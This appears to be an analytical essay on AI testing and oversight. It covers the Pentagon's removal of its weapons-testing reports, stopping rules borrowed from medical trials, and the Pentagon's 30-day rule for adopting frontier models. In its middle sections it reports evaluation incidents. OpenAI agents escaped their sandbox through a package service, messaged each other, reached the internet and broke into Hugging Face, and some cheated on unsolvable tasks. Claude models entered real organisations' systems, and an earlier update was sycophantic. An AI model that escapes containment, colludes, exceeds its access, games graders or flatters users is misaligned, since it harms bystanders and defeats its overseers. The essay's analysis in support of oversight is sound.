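On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a defence access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of US weaknesses.

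Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded in August that the department restore the reports. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling, and POGO points to a second law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. POGO also found that anyone with the address could still open many of the files on 17 August.

The department's concern is plausible, because AI does make it easier to piece together sensitive information from many small facts. But foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy these reports, so hiding the links would barely slow them down. Hiding them does make the reports harder to find for journalists, voters and engineers who could learn from past failures. If particular details have become too sensitive, the office could leave them out of future editions and publish the rest.

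### AI tests that reached outside systems

A test can also harm people who have never heard of it. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI ran each AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most settings, apart from one another. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, agents misused this service to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research network.

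The tasks added to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed during the incident. Agents stuck on them started looking for answers on other companies' computers. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, so the break-in did not raise their scores, but they wrongly expected the grader to check their method as well.

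In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents sending each other messages and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. Security staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume, but the leaders handling the response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. The agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, after an alert about its own network.

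OpenAI has since locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. It is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring what models write as they reason. These measures address the causes OpenAI found, but it is too early to know whether they are enough. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but they needed records that only OpenAI held. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

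Nine days after OpenAI first admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic announced similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the test environments. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, which its first search had missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from the one at UK AISI, where the testers had left internet access on deliberately.

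There is less evidence about what Anthropic changed. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), lists a temporary halt in training, tighter security and organisational changes.

In OpenAI's case the developer ran the test, while in Anthropic's an outside partner built it, so using outsiders does not by itself make a test safe. It may even add a risk if each party assumes the other has checked whether the test environment is connected to the internet. Someone should have the job of trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before any model runs there.

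### Consent and stopping rules

People who take part in medical research have three protections. Before a trial starts, an ethics committee reviews the plan and can reject it. Patients normally hear about the risks and can refuse to take part or leave later. US committees can waive consent for some studies, mainly when the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without a waiver. In larger or riskier trials, an independent monitoring committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping.

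The monitoring committee needs a stopping rule set in advance, because repeated looks at the data produce false alarms. If two treatments are equally good and the committee compares them five times at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone will produce at least one apparent difference in about 14% of trials. Committees therefore require much stronger evidence to stop a trial at an early look, though they may accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

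Consent can't protect bystanders in a test of an AI agent, because nobody knows beforehand whose computers the agent might enter, so the other two protections have to be stronger. A review before the test could cover how the agent is isolated, which tasks it gets and what it can do when it is stuck. The reviewers should include someone whose deadlines don't depend on the result.

The stopping rule can be simpler than in medicine, because a single unauthorised connection is enough reason to stop. OpenAI's timeline records the first on 26 May, 45 days before an agent obtained working credentials for Hugging Face. Halting all related runs then would probably have prevented the attack, but only if the team that saw the connection had known the rule and had the authority to apply it. False alarms would interrupt expensive work, so a company might pause only the affected runs while somebody investigates.

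Users of a staged release are somewhere between patients and bystanders. They chose to use a chatbot and can stop, but few of the people who received OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 would have known that the model had changed. Asking for consent before every small update would be pointless, because people would dismiss the notice. For larger changes, a company could let users stay on the old version and keep those most at risk, such as people who have talked about suicide, out of the first stages. Friends and relatives harmed by a user's bad decision cannot opt out, and neither can civilians near a target that software has wrongly marked.

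### Trials that outlast the model

This review takes time, and the developer may replace the model before a slow trial produces results. The Oxford trial of medical advice tested GPT-4o, and by the time the results appeared, OpenAI could reply that its newer models were much better at health questions.

It is hard to finish a large trial before the developer releases a newer model. The trial at Penda's clinics took roughly three months to follow about 9,300 patients. Detecting a modest effect on health would require at least 21,600 patients, which would take about seven months at the same pace, plus time to analyse the results. If the developer releases a new model every few months, one or two newer models would be out by the time the trial finished.

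This trial found clinicians ignoring good advice, a problem in clinics that will probably persist with the next model. Measured error rates go out of date much faster. Long trials are therefore most useful for questions about people and procedures, while developers can rerun short tests on each new version.

### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The strategy also created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the deadline.

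The argument for the rule is that delay is also a risk, because users keep working with an older model that makes more mistakes while adversaries may already have a better one. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the rule, agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. An invented example shows how both sides can be partly right. A staff makes 10,000 requests a month, and the old model gets 5% of them wrong. A new model, which will be replaced after six months, normally gets 3% wrong, but it has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that makes it get 20% wrong. Testing always reveals the fault, which otherwise goes unnoticed.

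| Plan | Errors in six months if the new model is sound | Errors if it is faulty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Field the new model at once | 1,800 | 12,000 | 2,820 |
| Test for one month first | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Test for five months first | 2,800 | 3,000 | 2,820 |

A one-month test is clearly the best plan here, and a five-month test is no better than no test. But the table weights all errors equally. If the faulty model's errors could kill people, a commander might reasonably prefer the slower test.

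A 30-day deadline could therefore be sensible if the testers had test cases, users and pass marks in place on the first day. Kane and Chaudhry's main criticism is that they don't. The June memorandum made the assurance of AI systems one of its four pillars, but named no office to do the work and provided no money for it. In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies with frontier models allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The department had 378 reported uses of AI in February, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes staffing and coordination problems in its chief AI office's oversight of responsible use.

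Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushing could slow adoption, because operators stop using a system when nobody has established how it fails. That is plausible, though they cite no case of it happening under this rule. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Current models may do much better, but the wide range is a good reason to test each use separately.

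The right amount of testing depends heavily on how the model will be used. If 30 analysts try a model 20 times a day for 20 working days and see no serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 4,000 on the failure rate. If failures depend on how each analyst writes, the bound rises to 1 in 10. Either bound may be acceptable for drafting routine letters. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. A 1% error rate in such a list would mean about ten mistaken targets in a day.

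### Faster ways to approve a new version

One partial answer is to approve a process instead of each version. The FDA's change control plans work this way for medical devices, and the Pentagon could approve the tests that every new model has to pass for a given use. The tests would then be ready before the model. But a process covers only the faults its designers thought of. For example, the sycophantic model passed OpenAI's review in April 2025 because no required test measured sycophancy. An independent office could reduce this risk by fully testing a few releases chosen at random.

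Another is to retest only what has changed. This works well for a new camera or a redesigned screen. A new model can change any answer, but testers can still save effort by giving the old and new models the same cases and grading only those where the answers differ. Suppose the answers differ in 60 of 1,000 cases. Experts find that the new model is right and the old one wrong in 35 of these, the reverse in 15, and both wrong in 10. The change in accuracy is

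(35 − 15)/1,000 ± 1.96 × √(35 + 15 − 20²/1,000)/1,000,

or an improvement of 2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4. The experts have graded 60 cases instead of 1,000. However, the comparison covers only single answers to old questions. It can't show whether people trust the new model too much or whether it behaves differently on a task that lasts several hours, so the evaluators still need a short trial with users after a large change.

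The third option is limited use while evidence accumulates. In the example above, the staff could send 10% of requests to the new model for the first month and the other 90% to the old one. The average number of errors over six months would be about 2,097, almost the same as with a separate one-month test, and the evidence would come from real work. This is probably the best of the three options where mistakes are reversible and somebody checks the output, but it is a poor choice where a single mistake could be fatal or where the people at risk are bystanders.

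Limited use can also become general use without anyone deciding it should. The Pentagon has long allowed small production runs of weapons before testing is complete, and Conahan reported in 1989 that only three of ten such decisions had followed an operational test. The Air Force planned to buy 210 C-17 transport aircraft and asked for 40 of them at this early stage, nearly twice the 10% the inspector general treated as the limit. By then, cancelling or redesigning the aircraft would have been very expensive. An AI model costs far less to withdraw, but staff who have rebuilt their work around it will resist losing it. A limited approval should therefore set a maximum number of users and an expiry date that is extended only if the evidence supports it.
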